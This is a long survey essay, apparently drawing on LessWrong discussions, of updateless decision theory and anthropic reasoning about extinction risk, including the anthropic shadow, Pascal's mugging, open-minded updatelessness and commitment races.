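An updateless agent can use this reply without lowering any probability. Take a world of prior weight m in which one honest being can save N lives, while rN copies of the agent receive dishonest offers that look the same. If a life is worth v dollars to the agent, the policy of paying has a value of about

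m × N × (v − 5r)

The agent should pay if v is greater than 5r, where r is the number of fake offers for each life at stake. N has no effect on this answer, just as it had almost none on Tomasik's ratio, but it still multiplies the total. Worlds like this one will therefore outweigh every ordinary consideration, and the agent's choice will depend on r, which nobody knows how to estimate.

A cleverer mugger could also describe a world without fakes, in which one person decides the fate of N others who never receive any offer. A follower of SSA whose reference class includes all those people would penalise this hypothesis by a factor of about N, because only one of them is in the position to decide. An updateless agent does not apply this penalty, so it needs either a leverage penalty in its prior from the start or a limit on what it can care about.

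In another LessWrong discussion, a defender of anthropic decision theory replied that this trouble affects every theory that calculates expected value, and that in the simplest hypotheses with vast numbers of copies, the universe is just large, which gives no reason to do anything strange. Both points are fair, and they show that counting copies is no worse than ordinary expected utility, but they don't show how to answer the mugger.

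The participant who stated the rule in *Irrationality Game III* had a more definite proposal. An agent would weight each region of space and time that a starting point could affect by how simply a program can describe it, and would steeply discount later events within each region. The other participant at first thought that the sum over regions would be infinite, because a time 3↑↑↑3 years from now is easy to describe, and by then random fluctuations would have produced an enormous number of short-lived observers. They agreed that the sum is finite once the discount puts a ceiling on the utility of each region, so the agent needs bounded utility as well as the weights.

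Bounded utility means that no outcome is worth more than some fixed amount. If the ceiling is B, a world of prior weight m can never add more than mB to the value of a policy, and the agent can keep its $5. But extra lives must then count for less and less. Suppose a world with n happy people has a utility of n/(n + 10¹⁰). Saving 10 billion people is then worth 0.5 if nobody else exists, but only about 10⁻²⁴ if there are 10²² others. An agent with these values would usually act as if the universe were small, because it can add little utility in a large one.

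In *All of drnickbone's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong contributor objected to Armstrong that an agent has no basis for acting on one theory of physics over another, whatever it measures, when every candidate universe is large enough for the copies in it to bring utility to its maximum. Armstrong replied that there may still be a correct decision even where probabilities cannot be calculated. An agent might not care about certain universes, or might count only what each observer could expect to encounter within 20 million light years. He conceded that the infinite case remained unsolved.

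Another option is to give each person a moral weight that depends on how simply a program could locate them. This keeps the total finite without treating any one life as negligible because others exist. A program can find someone on the original Earth more easily than one of their copies in a vast array of simulations, so short-term help loses part of the advantage that Tomasik gave it. Most people in the far future would also be hard to locate, so long-term help would lose value too. Tomasik thought that only a detailed calculation could show which effect is larger.

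## What past survival says about extinction risk, 2010–2024

Anyone who studies past dangers belongs to a species that survived them, whether the dangers were large or small, so some writers have concluded that survival is little or no evidence of the size of a risk. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised this problem for disasters that could destroy the planet or the observable universe, and sought an estimate that did not rely on Earth's survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* and claimed that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the risk of events that leave no observers.

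### A risk 5.5 times larger than it looks

Their simplest model covers one period of the past. A catastrophe happens in that period with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that we exist, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the catastrophe happened at

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. The formula then gives 1/11. The true probability of 1/2 is 5.5 times as large, and Ćirković and colleagues called this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q, the chance of survival, approaches zero, so they concluded that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. Ćirković had already published the same equations and example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks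 Problem* (2007). He attributed the result to an asymmetry in time, since we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but not traces of one from yesterday.

Ćirković and colleagues thought the bias applied to poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from Earth's record. They listed asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares. Nobody could ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have killed everyone. Estimating the frequency of impacts by counting asteroids through a telescope avoids this bias.

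The same paper contains a more general model, which does not seem to support the claim. There are N occasions for a disaster. On each, a disaster happens with probability α, and any disaster is lethal with probability β. The chance that humanity survives and finds k disasters in its past is

[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

Since β appears only in the last factor, the lethality of disasters doesn't affect what we can infer from the record about their frequency. Ćirković and colleagues start with every value of α and β equally likely. After two disasters on four occasions, the average estimate of α is 1/2, the same as it would be if disasters never killed anyone. The average estimate of β falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because people seldom survive two very lethal disasters, so survival is ordinary evidence of safety in this model.

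### A coin that may be deadly

Suppose a coin is either safe or kills you with probability 1/2 each time someone tosses it, and you start by giving each possibility a probability of 1/2. You survive three tosses. If you accept the shadow argument, you reason that survival was the only thing you could have observed, so you still give the deadly coin a probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule lowers that to 1/9, because you would have only a 1/8 chance of surviving three tosses of a deadly coin.

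A UDT agent keeps the prior weights and asks where a decision about the fourth toss takes effect:

| Branch | Prior weight |
|---|---|
| Safe coin, alive after three tosses | 1/2 |
| Deadly coin, alive after three tosses | 1/16 |
| Deadly coin, dead by the third toss | 7/16 |

The decision has no effect in the last row. The other two weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the agent acts as if the coin were deadly with probability 1/9. Updating gives the same probability, because updating and choosing a policy agree whenever the response to an event matters only where the event occurs.

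Suppose that surviving the fourth toss gains 1 unit of utility and dying loses L units. The policy of accepting the toss has an expected utility of (17 − L)/32, so accepting is better than refusing if L is below 17. Someone who still gives the deadly coin a probability of 1/2 expects to die with probability 1/4, and refuses if L is above 3. If L is 10, refusing lowers the policy's expected utility by 7/32.

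### Planning before the danger

In 2023 Christopher King, a LessWrong contributor, argued that shadow reasoning is reflectively inconsistent. He meant that someone who reasons this way, when planning before they face the danger, will want their later self to reason differently.

King's example is a coin marked 0 on one side and 1 on the other, which either always lands on 0 or is fair. You die if it lands on 1. Before each toss you state a probability p that it will, and your friend Timmy receives cookies according to how accurate you were, whether or not you survive. After seven zeros in a row, the shadow argument leaves the two hypotheses at even odds, which makes p equal to 1/4. But before the game starts, you can work out that this situation has weight 1/2 if the coin is harmless and 1/256 if it is fair. The forecast that earns Timmy the most is therefore 1/258, which is also what Bayes'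 rule gives. On King's scale, where a perfect forecast scores 1,000, planning to say 1/4 instead would lower the expected score by about 30 points on this toss alone.

King also gave a general argument against correcting for the anthropic shadow. Any problem in which the agent may die can be altered so that, instead of dying, the agent goes on existing but can only do nothing, and every outcome keeps its utility. The best policy stays the same, because an agent that can only do nothing affects the world exactly as much as a dead one. He called this principle "ghosts are as good as gone". In the altered problem the agent never stops existing, so nothing is hidden from it and there is no shadow to correct for. The best policy for the original problem therefore makes no correction either.

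One reader objected that what people expect after death does affect their choices, since someone who expects heaven will take risks that someone who expects hell will not. King replied that his artificial state begins only when all experience has ended, so it would come after any afterlife. This answers the objection, because any value or suffering after death is already part of the utilities that the device leaves unchanged. He compared the start of this state to the end of a training episode for a reinforcement learning agent, which counts as death for planning purposes because the agent doesn't plan beyond it, even though the program still exists.

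King's argument also applies to strange runs of luck, such as a particle accelerator that keeps breaking down before anyone can use it. Some people had suggested that such a run should make us suspect that the machine would destroy the world, because nobody would be left to notice in worlds where it worked. But if each breakdown has a probability of 1/10 whether or not the machine is dangerous, ten in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion either way, so they don't change the odds that it is deadly. If the run became too long to put down to chance, King thought we should suspect that something was protecting us, and that we could rely on it more the longer it had done so. A shadow reasoner would instead become more afraid with each escape.

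King acknowledged a gap in the argument from planning, which needs an agent who existed before the danger and could have made a plan. He was born too late to plan for the Cold War, so he could not strictly accuse himself of inconsistency about it, but he thought that a theory on which the rules changed at his birth would be very unnatural. UDT instead avoids needing such an agent by judging policies with a prior from before any observation, including the observation that one has been born, though this requires prior weights that no living person ever held.

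### Hidden coins and games without warnings

Another reader gave a case in which you should think the risk is higher after surviving. You die only if two coins both land on 1 in the same toss. Each coin has an even chance of being fair and an even chance of being able to land only on 0, so at the start the risk on each toss is 1/16. If only one coin lands on 1 in the first toss and only the other does in the second, you survive both tosses and learn that both coins are fair. The risk on the next toss is then 1/4, four times your original estimate.

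King agreed with the calculation but denied that it had anything to do with death. If two 1s revealed a diamond instead of killing you, the same tosses would make you more confident of finding the diamond. The near misses raised the estimated risk, and anybody watching could have used them as evidence.

They then considered a version with a hidden coin. Suppose you see only one of the coins, and it has landed on 0 three times. You were never in danger on those tosses, whatever the hidden coin did, so your survival is no evidence about it, and there is still an even chance that it is fair. If somebody now fixes the visible coin to show 1, you face a 1/4 risk of death on the next toss, and your past survival does not indicate this danger. They concluded that you should update on the coins you can see but not on the hidden one. This conclusion needs a qualification, because if the visible coin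 lands on 1 and you live, the hidden coin must have landed on 0, and the probability that it is fair falls to 1/3.

Another contributor made a more determined defence of the anthropic shadow, using an example in which nobody dies. You fire a revolver at an antique vase, spinning the cylinder before each shot. Between one and five of the six chambers are loaded, but you don't know how many. Each empty chamber earns you a reward, and you can stop and keep the vase at any time before it breaks. With n loaded chambers, playing until the vase breaks earns (6 − n)/n rewards on average, so you should play only if that is worth more than the vase. Every empty chamber suggests that n is small, which encourages you to continue. If starting was a mistake, you can learn this only from the shot that breaks the vase. The contributor concluded that no useful update is possible during the game.

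Readers answered that a probability can change without changing a decision. If the revolver has either one loaded chamber or five, with even odds, one empty chamber moves the odds to 5 to 1 in favor of one. The best plan for the rest of the game is then the same as for someone who starts at those odds. They also pointed out that the update can change a decision when the player did not choose to start. With the deadly coin, a single toss is worth accepting at the outset only if the loss from death is less than 3 units. This limit rises to 5 after one survival, 9 after two and 17 after three. If the loss is 10, a player should refuse the first three tosses, but a player who is forced through them and survives should accept the fourth.

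The contributor accepted the point about forced players, and it applies to extinction, because most people alive today did not choose the risks that earlier generations ran. The vase example still illustrates a danger of learning by trial and error. When the only possible bad news is ruin, each success makes a reckless player more confident, and the player never learns from experience to stop. The remedy is to find out about the revolver some other way before firing it.

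### Where the missing evidence went

These arguments judge policies, but Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, also rejects the shadow using ordinary beliefs about one's own position. Taylor had expected SSA to support the shadow, but found on working through an example that it did not. Suppose the world is equally likely to have a high or a low latent risk of nuclear war. If a cold war takes place, it causes extinction with probability 99% in the high-risk case and 10% in the low-risk case. A billion people live before the cold war and, unless it kills everyone, another billion live after it.

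You find yourself living after the cold war. Under SSA, you are a random draw from the people in your world, and in every world where humanity survived the war, half of them live afterwards. That fraction is the same for both levels of risk, so the odds depend only on the chances of survival, 1% under high risk and 90% under low risk. The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, and the probability of high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%. SIA gives the same answer. Under SIA, low risk starts with a slightly higher probability, because dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average, and survival then changes that probability less. The two rules give different answers only if the worlds that fit your observations differ in population.

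Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explained how the figure of 5.5 could be correct and still mislead. Consider a million planets where an eruption has a probability of 1/2 in each period, and another million where it has a probability of 1/11. As before, life survives an eruption with probability 0.1. After 11 periods, the expected numbers are roughly:

| | Eruption probability 1/2 | Eruption probability 1/11 |
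|---|---|---|
| Planets with survivors | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Planets with survivors and exactly one eruption in the record | 537 | 38,600 |

Survivors on the dangerous planets tend to see too few eruptions. About 39% of them find exactly one in their record, compared with 10% of survivors on the safer planets. That difference alone would favour the dangerous kind of planet by about 4 to 1, but there are 280 safer planets with survivors for every dangerous one. Together, these figures favour the safer kind by 72 to 1, so the observed frequency of 1/11 is a good estimate. For a single planet that is equally likely to be of either kind, the numbers in the last row are proportional to the prior weights of the worlds where someone sees this record, so a UDT agent uses the same 72 to 1.

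Thomas called the mistake base-rate neglect. A doctor who relies on a test result without asking how common the disease is makes the same mistake. Thomas found it in two other estimates. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. Survival for that long is about a million times as probable if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million as if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to study its past, and adjusted for this by assuming that humanity would last until such people appeared. If that takes the whole 200,000 years, the adjustment removes all the evidence. Thomas replied that humanity had to survive to produce such people, so their existence is part of the evidence.

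Tegmark and Bostrom had avoided relying on the survival record by using the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters that wipe out whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. They inferred with 95% confidence that such disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas got a limit of about 4.5 billion years from the fact that none has reached us in 13.7 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is a little over half as long, so they lost fairly little by avoiding a disputed argument.

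Thomas also tried to undercut the intuition behind the anthropic shadow with an example. Jack lives on Earth and studies its record of eruptions. Jill studies the same record from Mars, where nothing threatens her. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, only Jill could have found out. But both know that this did not happen. Their evidence differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no evident bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So if Jill should take Earth's long survival as a sign of safety, Jack should too.

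Thomas's account of what Jill should believe relied on a principle that he expected others to dispute. He held that in normal situations, where you know who you are, you should match your confidence to the known chances. Someone could instead match the two in an imagined situation where they don't know which person they are. Learning their identity would then favour worlds with few people, as in the Doomsday Argument. Thomas did not think that any shadow remained, but he accepted that a complete analysis depends on this choice.

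### The reference class that brings it back

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion and identified two conditions for the shadow to exist. There must be so many inhabited planets that some have survivors however high the risk is, and you must treat yourself as a random draw from only those observers at the same stage of their planet's history as you. Under SSA with that reference class, the planets that died are excluded from the calculation, so survival is no longer evidence about the risk. Crisford thought this class arbitrary and hard even to define for aliens.

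A simpler defence of the anthropic shadow is that nobody should ever be surprised to exist. Crisford answered with a game that uses two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger on yourself and survive. You must then play again, with either gun. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would not mind switching. But people who plan to keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who plan to switch survive about once in 1,000 games, because they always use the dangerous gun once.

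Commenters on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, returned to the question of several planets. Lukas Finnveden calculated an example with two planets that face the same risk of catastrophe, either 1/2 or 1/10, with even prior odds. An observer on a surviving planet gives the higher risk a probability of 0.357 under SIA and 0.385 under SSA with everyone in the reference class. Another participant argued that this small difference comes from the Doomsday Argument, because SSA still favours worlds with fewer people, and that both rules treat survival as evidence of safety. Finnveden found this convincing. They agreed that a reference class limited to one stage of history would probably produce a real shadow, but neither knew of anyone who had argued for such a class.

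Armstrong's approach suggests what people would have to value to act as if survival had taught them nothing. Suppose a million planets all face the deadly coin, or all face the safe one. After three tosses, about 125,000 planets have survivors in the first case and a million in the second. If the survivors decide alike and care about the total result, the safe case has eight times the weight. If they care only about the average result among planets that have reached their stage, the two cases have equal weight, and the survivors will act as if they had learned nothing. Few people have such values, which would make an agent indifferent to whether its choice helped a hundred planets or a million.

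### When the choice affects who is there to make it

In all these cases, the agent's choice does not affect whether it survived to make that choice. Benja Fallenstein, co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described a case where a choice does affect whether the person is there to make it. You wake in the year 2100, and Omega, the predictor from counterfactual mugging, hands you a button that will hurt you if you press it. Omega explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without offering the button.

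Suppose flourishing and extinction each have a prior weight of 1/2, Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time, humanity's survival is worth a million units, and pressing the button loses 1 unit. A UDT agent does not press, because humanity survives with weight 1/2 under either policy. The policy of pressing only adds the loss of 1 unit in the half of cases where the agent receives the button, so it is worth half a unit less than refusing. Someone who instead updates on having the button, and then on each possible choice, finds that humanity has survived with probability 99% if they press and 1% if they do not, so pressing seems to gain almost 980,000 units.

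The update goes wrong because the choice determines which worlds contain someone holding the button. The two conditional expectations describe different sets of worlds, so comparing them attributes to the button a difference it did not cause. Fallenstein considered defending the update as a value judgment that worlds where you are not there to choose have zero utility. This view also recommends pressing, and it lets the choice depend on where zero is set on the utility scale, although adding a constant to every utility should make no difference.

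One reader thought that anyone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem should also press the button. Another answered that the two choices differ when you judge them in advance. A policy of taking one box leads the predictor to fill it, while a policy of pressing doesn't help humanity and only changes the circumstances in which Omega offers the button.

Fallenstein's conclusion that updating is hopeless in general goes further than the example supports. A causal reasoner who updates would also refuse to press, since pressing cannot cause humanity to have survived, so the example counts only against combining updating with evidential reasoning. Causal reasoners who update do fail in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the hitchhiker's survival depends on a prediction of his choice, and that case therefore counts against updating itself.

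### Reading the Cold War

Natural hazards such as asteroid impacts do not depend on predictions of what people will do if they survive, so survival is ordinary evidence about the risk. The same usually holds when people cite survival of the Cold War, but the strength of that evidence depends on which hypotheses one compares. Taylor's odds of 90 to 1 come from assuming that the dangerous world had only a 1% chance of surviving. If one compares a 30% risk of extinction with a 10% risk, survival lowers the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to about 44%. Survival nearly rules out the view that extinction was almost certain, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger was moderate or small.

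The difference can still affect what people should spend on safety. If a programme would halve the risk in another confrontation of the same kind, it would cut the risk by 49.5 percentage points in Taylor's high-risk world and by 5 in the low-risk world. With odds of 90 to 1 for low risk, the average reduction is about 5.5 points, and most of it comes from the low-risk world because that world is so much more probable. Someone who refuses to learn from survival and keeps even odds expects a reduction of about 27 points, and would pay five times as much for the programme.

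In a remark that Taylor reported, Michael Vassar argued against the anthropic shadow on the grounds that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If nuclear wars were common but rarely killed everyone, most observers would live after at least one of them and would find its traces. People could therefore easily have observed such a war, so no selection effect explains its absence.

Close calls need separate treatment because an estimate based only on survival leaves out the evidence they provide. A false alarm that officers recognise in time is like a toss of two coins in which only one lands on 1. It shows that one safeguard can fail and gives some evidence that another works. A history with many close calls can therefore justify more fear than a quiet one of the same length, even though humanity survived both.

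Updating and planning usually agree, but deterrence is an exception because rival governments try to predict each other. What a government would do after an attack affects whether the attack comes, so its response matters even in worlds where no one attacks. A government that waits until after an attack to ask what retaliation can still achieve may choose not to retaliate, and an enemy who foresees this has less reason to hold back. The value of a policy of retaliation therefore depends on its effects in peacetime as well as in war. The policy may still be bad, since predictions can fail and carrying it out could do enormous harm.

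*A Pin and a Balloon*, a later defence of the shadow, accepts that the shadow probably shortens Earth's habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, which still leaves millions of years. But it argues that we are more likely to live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. Its main example is runaway global warming. If long survival is evidence of safety, it counts against a natural catastrophe being overdue, but it is much weaker evidence about actions that nobody has taken before. The climate's long stability is evidence about the disturbances it has already been through. If human emissions push it outside that range, they are like the hand that turns the visible coin to 1.

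## The dispute over refusing to update, 2023–2026

Reading the record of past dangers as a UDT agent would requires prior weights that nobody alive ever held. The people who developed the theory disagree about whether anyone should reason this way. In 2023 Wei Dai wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, and he listed seven problems he had once hoped to solve. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if supporters had presented this line of thinking as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. Another researcher replied that mathematical work already under way would deal with the seven problems. Dai answered that he still considered most of them wide open.

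### Choosing the moment to plan from

A textbook problem specifies the agent's prior, but a real agent has to get its own and may start with a poor one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), by the decision theorist Abram Demski, uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what can then go wrong. After a coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100, and it returns every week for ever with the same request about the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that you would pay. Judged before the toss, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so a UDT agent keeps paying. After a year it has lost $5,200 and gained nothing, and Demski suspected that many readers who were happy to pay the first time would by then feel foolish.

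His main argument does not rely on that feeling. Suppose the prior gives 1% weight to a planet of lizards who value updating for its own sake, and who give $1 million to anyone whose policy on Earth is to update. A policy of paying Omega once is then worth about $4,900, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000, so the agent refuses. Evidence that it is on Earth makes no difference, because the lizards reward what it does on Earth.

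The No-mega case poses a similar difficulty for a single choice, but Demski was worried about learning in general. To learn which world it lives in, an agent needs a broad prior that includes many strange worlds. An updateless agent with such a prior may let the strange worlds govern its behaviour forever, which would make what it learns useless to it.

Demski suggested that the agent follow UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that this earlier time advance without limit. Suppose the agent always plans from the halfway point of its life so far. If it learns in week 10 that the coin fell tails, it pays Omega until week 20 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because it did not know the latest result at the halfway point. It also eventually stops caring about the lizards.

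In a dialogue in Demski's essay, a critic objects that an agent that updates at all has a reason to turn itself into one that does not. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that one with a broad, ignorant prior probably would not. He then asks the critic to imagine choosing a prior for an AI that already has the correct human utility function. There are two candidates for the prior that people really hold, and an AI that acted on an even mixture of them would cause a catastrophe, judged by the correct one. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is correct and act on that. Demski thought that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a good reason to abandon a prior one has come to reject, but it does not settle how fast the planning moment should advance,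 and an agent that always moves it up to the present is simply updating.

A prior can also leave out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents who make a plan and then think of a possibility that had never occurred to them. Their example is a game of Chicken. A driver who can predict Alice's policy either drives straight at her or swerves, and then Alice chooses between the same two moves. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. When he drives straight at her anyway, she realises for the first time that he may be a crazy driver who never swerves.

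A closed-minded agent sticks to the plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior weight p she should have given to crazy drivers. Always driving straight is worth −10p and being ready to swerve is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. She is still updateless because she does not count this driver's behaviour as evidence that he is crazy.

A sane driver who predicts all this can drive straight at her to give her the idea. She will then swerve and lose 1 unit that a closed-minded driver would have kept. Macé and colleagues accepted this. If p is 1/2, driving straight regardless is worth −5, which is a lot to lose to avoid ever giving way to a sane driver. In a comment on Demski's essay, one of them added that philosophical reflection on how to set priors could be another reason to revise them.

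The choice of planning moment does not affect most reasoning about extinction. Someone who has survived three tosses of the possibly deadly coin gives the safe coin eight times the weight of the deadly one, whether they plan from before the first toss or after the third. The choice does matter for hazards that nobody had thought of. A person who fixed a prior in 1930 would have given no weight to nuclear war, and would still ignore it today if they were closed-minded. An open-minded planner gives it the weight it should have had, then treats the decades without a nuclear war as ordinary evidence.

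Planning from too late a moment can lead to serious mistakes when the evidence is one's own existence. In the earlier choice between the sparse world and the crowded one, with its 1,000 civilisations, an agent that chooses for all of them prefers the project for the sparse world by the prior odds of 3 to 1. If the agent first updates by SIA on the fact that it exists, the odds become 1,000 to 3 in favour of the crowded world. If it then still chooses for all 1,000 civilisations, it counts them twice and prefers the project for the crowded world by about 333 to 1.

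The agent can avoid this by not updating on its own existence and location, while still updating on evidence from telescopes, fossils and fallout records. This partial updatelessness gives the same answers as UDT about asteroids, the Great Filter and simulations, as long as nobody's behaviour depends on how the agent would have responded to different evidence.

### Facts that an agent could work out

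Dai's agent does not update on what it observes, but it does use the results of any calculation it makes before deciding. This makes it do badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has a much more powerful computer than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out what it predicted. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so the agent takes both. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can reason that such an agent will discover the prediction and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a person who could not do the calculation and just took the opaque box would get $1 million.

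Slepnev included this in a list of open problems in 2010, along with another where extra computing power is a handicap. Two players each write down a sum of money and receive it if the total is no more than $10. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who demands $9 from a superintelligent opponent will get it, because the opponent works out the demand and writes down $1. One reader objected that the predictor in the first problem might as well be a rock, since it does not depend on the agent's decision. Dai answered thirteen years later that the predictor reasons about how the agent thinks, and predicts two-boxing because it knows the agent will update on the result of its simulation.

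The obvious remedy is to be updateless about calculations as well. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) shows how to do this in part, using a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy for responding to anything it calculates later. It does not yet know what the predictor predicted, but it can tell that a policy of taking one box correlates with a full box. The predictor can follow this short calculation, so it fills the box. The agent then takes only that box, even after working out that it is full.

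An agent built this way will also pay when Omega uses a digit of π in place of a coin, if it chooses its policy early enough. Suppose the digit takes a million steps to calculate. After a thousand steps, both results still seem equally likely to the agent, and paying looks like a good deal. If it chooses after ten million steps, it knows the digit and refuses. Demski had no principle for deciding when to stop, and called the method "just a dirty trick". An agent that stops too early has chaotic probabilities, while one that stops too late already knows what it would have done better to ignore. In a comment under the post, he wrote that too little updating could hand control of an AI to beings that its designers do not think exist, while too much could lose the benefits of cooperating with distant agents.

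An agent with unlimited computing power could choose a complete policy before acting. *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* points out that a real agent has to start acting before it has solved that planning problem. Thinking longer improves its decision but gives it less control over anyone who predicts it. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which considers the π version of the mugging, questions whether anyone could achieve more than the partial updatelessness that Demski's method provides.

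Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, came to believe that no theory could remove this trade-off. Soto explained in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that learning the trillionth digit of π might help an agent in many situations it cannot foresee, but an agent that finds an even digit will no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found an odd one. An agent cannot avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. It has already lost the advantage of not updating if that decision depends on the facts, and otherwise it is relying on opinions it formed when it knew very little.

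Suppose two agents of this kind play Chicken. Each may fear that if it keeps thinking, it will discover that the other is going to drive straight, and will have to swerve itself. So each commits to driving straight before thinking further, and they crash. Decision theorists call this a commitment race.

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said he had caricatured such agents by calling them scared. But the past self still has to decide which facts its later actions may depend on, and two agents with different priors may decide in ways that clash. Soto did not expect greater intelligence to solve this, since it helps a Go player beat a human but not a copy of itself. He also suggested that agents who commit fully to an early prior may not survive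 for long, although agents who always adapt to others may lose most of their resources to exploitation.

One of Soto's readers preferred to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent that does this never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays Omega when the coin is ordinary. It will not pay when it can calculate the digit of π, but the reader accepted that loss because such cases seem rare. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and Nesov's unreliable calculator gives a reason for that doubt. Soto also thought that situations with the same structure might be common when agents who predict one another have to bargain. For people who do not expect to bargain with such agents, the reader's compromise looks better than full logical updatelessness, which nobody knows how to achieve.

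The compromise leaves most conclusions about extinction unchanged. Suppose physicists need a long calculation to find out whether an experiment would destroy the Earth, and both answers have equal prior weight. Cancelling the experiment loses 1 unit and destroying the Earth loses a million. The policy of cancelling only if the calculation shows danger is worth −0.5, and always cancelling is worth −1. Physicists who update on the result follow the better policy, because nobody rewards them for what they would have done if the calculation had given the other answer.

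Known chemistry may also determine how easily life begins. Anyone who calculated that life is extremely rare could then leave the possibility of a crowded universe out of their plans. Only rivals who predict one another have a reason to ignore what they could work out, and doing so can be very dangerous for them. In a game of Chicken where the crash is nuclear war, two governments that commit early to never backing down cause a war that either could have prevented by learning about the other first.

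### Paying for a world that did not happen

Even an agent with a good prior and unlimited computing power may see no reason to hand over $100 once it knows that the coin fell tails. Academic philosophers can explain why paying can look attractive by saying that people would sometimes be better off if they were irrational, which Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* as the standard view. In one of his examples, Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. Paying is better for Donald once she has threatened him, as in the case of the AI and the computer virus, but she would leave him alone if she knew that he would refuse. On the standard view, he has a reason to become someone who refuses, if he can do so before the threat, but refusing is still irrational once he has received it. Likewise, an agent has a reason to become one that pays Omega, if it can do so before the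 coin is tossed, but paying is still irrational once it knows that the coin fell tails.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that theories such as UDT have never been rivals to causal and evidential decision theory, and that "commitment theory" would be a better name for them. Causal decision theory would then be about what to do now, and commitment theory about what to bind oneself to do. This works well for people who can make commitments, but someone who hears of the game only after the toss can no longer commit in advance and still has to decide whether to pay.

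Demski has since argued against this kind of reconciliation. He sees an agent as a large number of decisions with a shared purpose, and thinks good advice should not set those decisions against one another. He would test a decision procedure by its average result over the whole problem, heads as well as tails, and a procedure that pays does better on this test. He admitted that UDT, unlike causal and evidential decision theory, needs someone to supply it with a prior. He also allowed that an agent might want its utility in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be, and therefore prefer not to pay. The test gives such an agent no reason to change its mind.

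Soto had described agents who refuse to pay as working against their earlier selves, because before the toss they want to commit to paying. One of his readers replied that a sophisticated planner, as philosophers use the term, doesn't work against her earlier self. She predicts what she will do at every later stage and plans accordingly. She knows that she will refuse on tails, so she never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Dai answered that the planner would still, if she could, rewrite herself before the toss as someone who pays. The reader agreed that the planner might not choose to keep her way of choosing, but asked Soto whether the instability he had described was really a fault.

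One of the problems on Dai's own list suggests that it may not be. In it, 100 agents meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with Dorothea's payoffs. Ninety-nine are copies who follow UDT and one is a causal reasoner, but nobody can tell which. The copies cooperate, since each is almost certainly playing against another copy, and they get about 2.97 on average. The causal reasoner defects and gets 5. It would get only 3 if it became a UDT agent, so it has good reason to stay as it is. One reader compared its position to that of someone who knows they can get away with cheating when everyone else thinks they can't. The comparison explains why the causal reasoner does well, but doesn't show that anything is wrong with UDT. Dai worried that people might be in the causal reasoner's position, and would then lose by adopting UDT.

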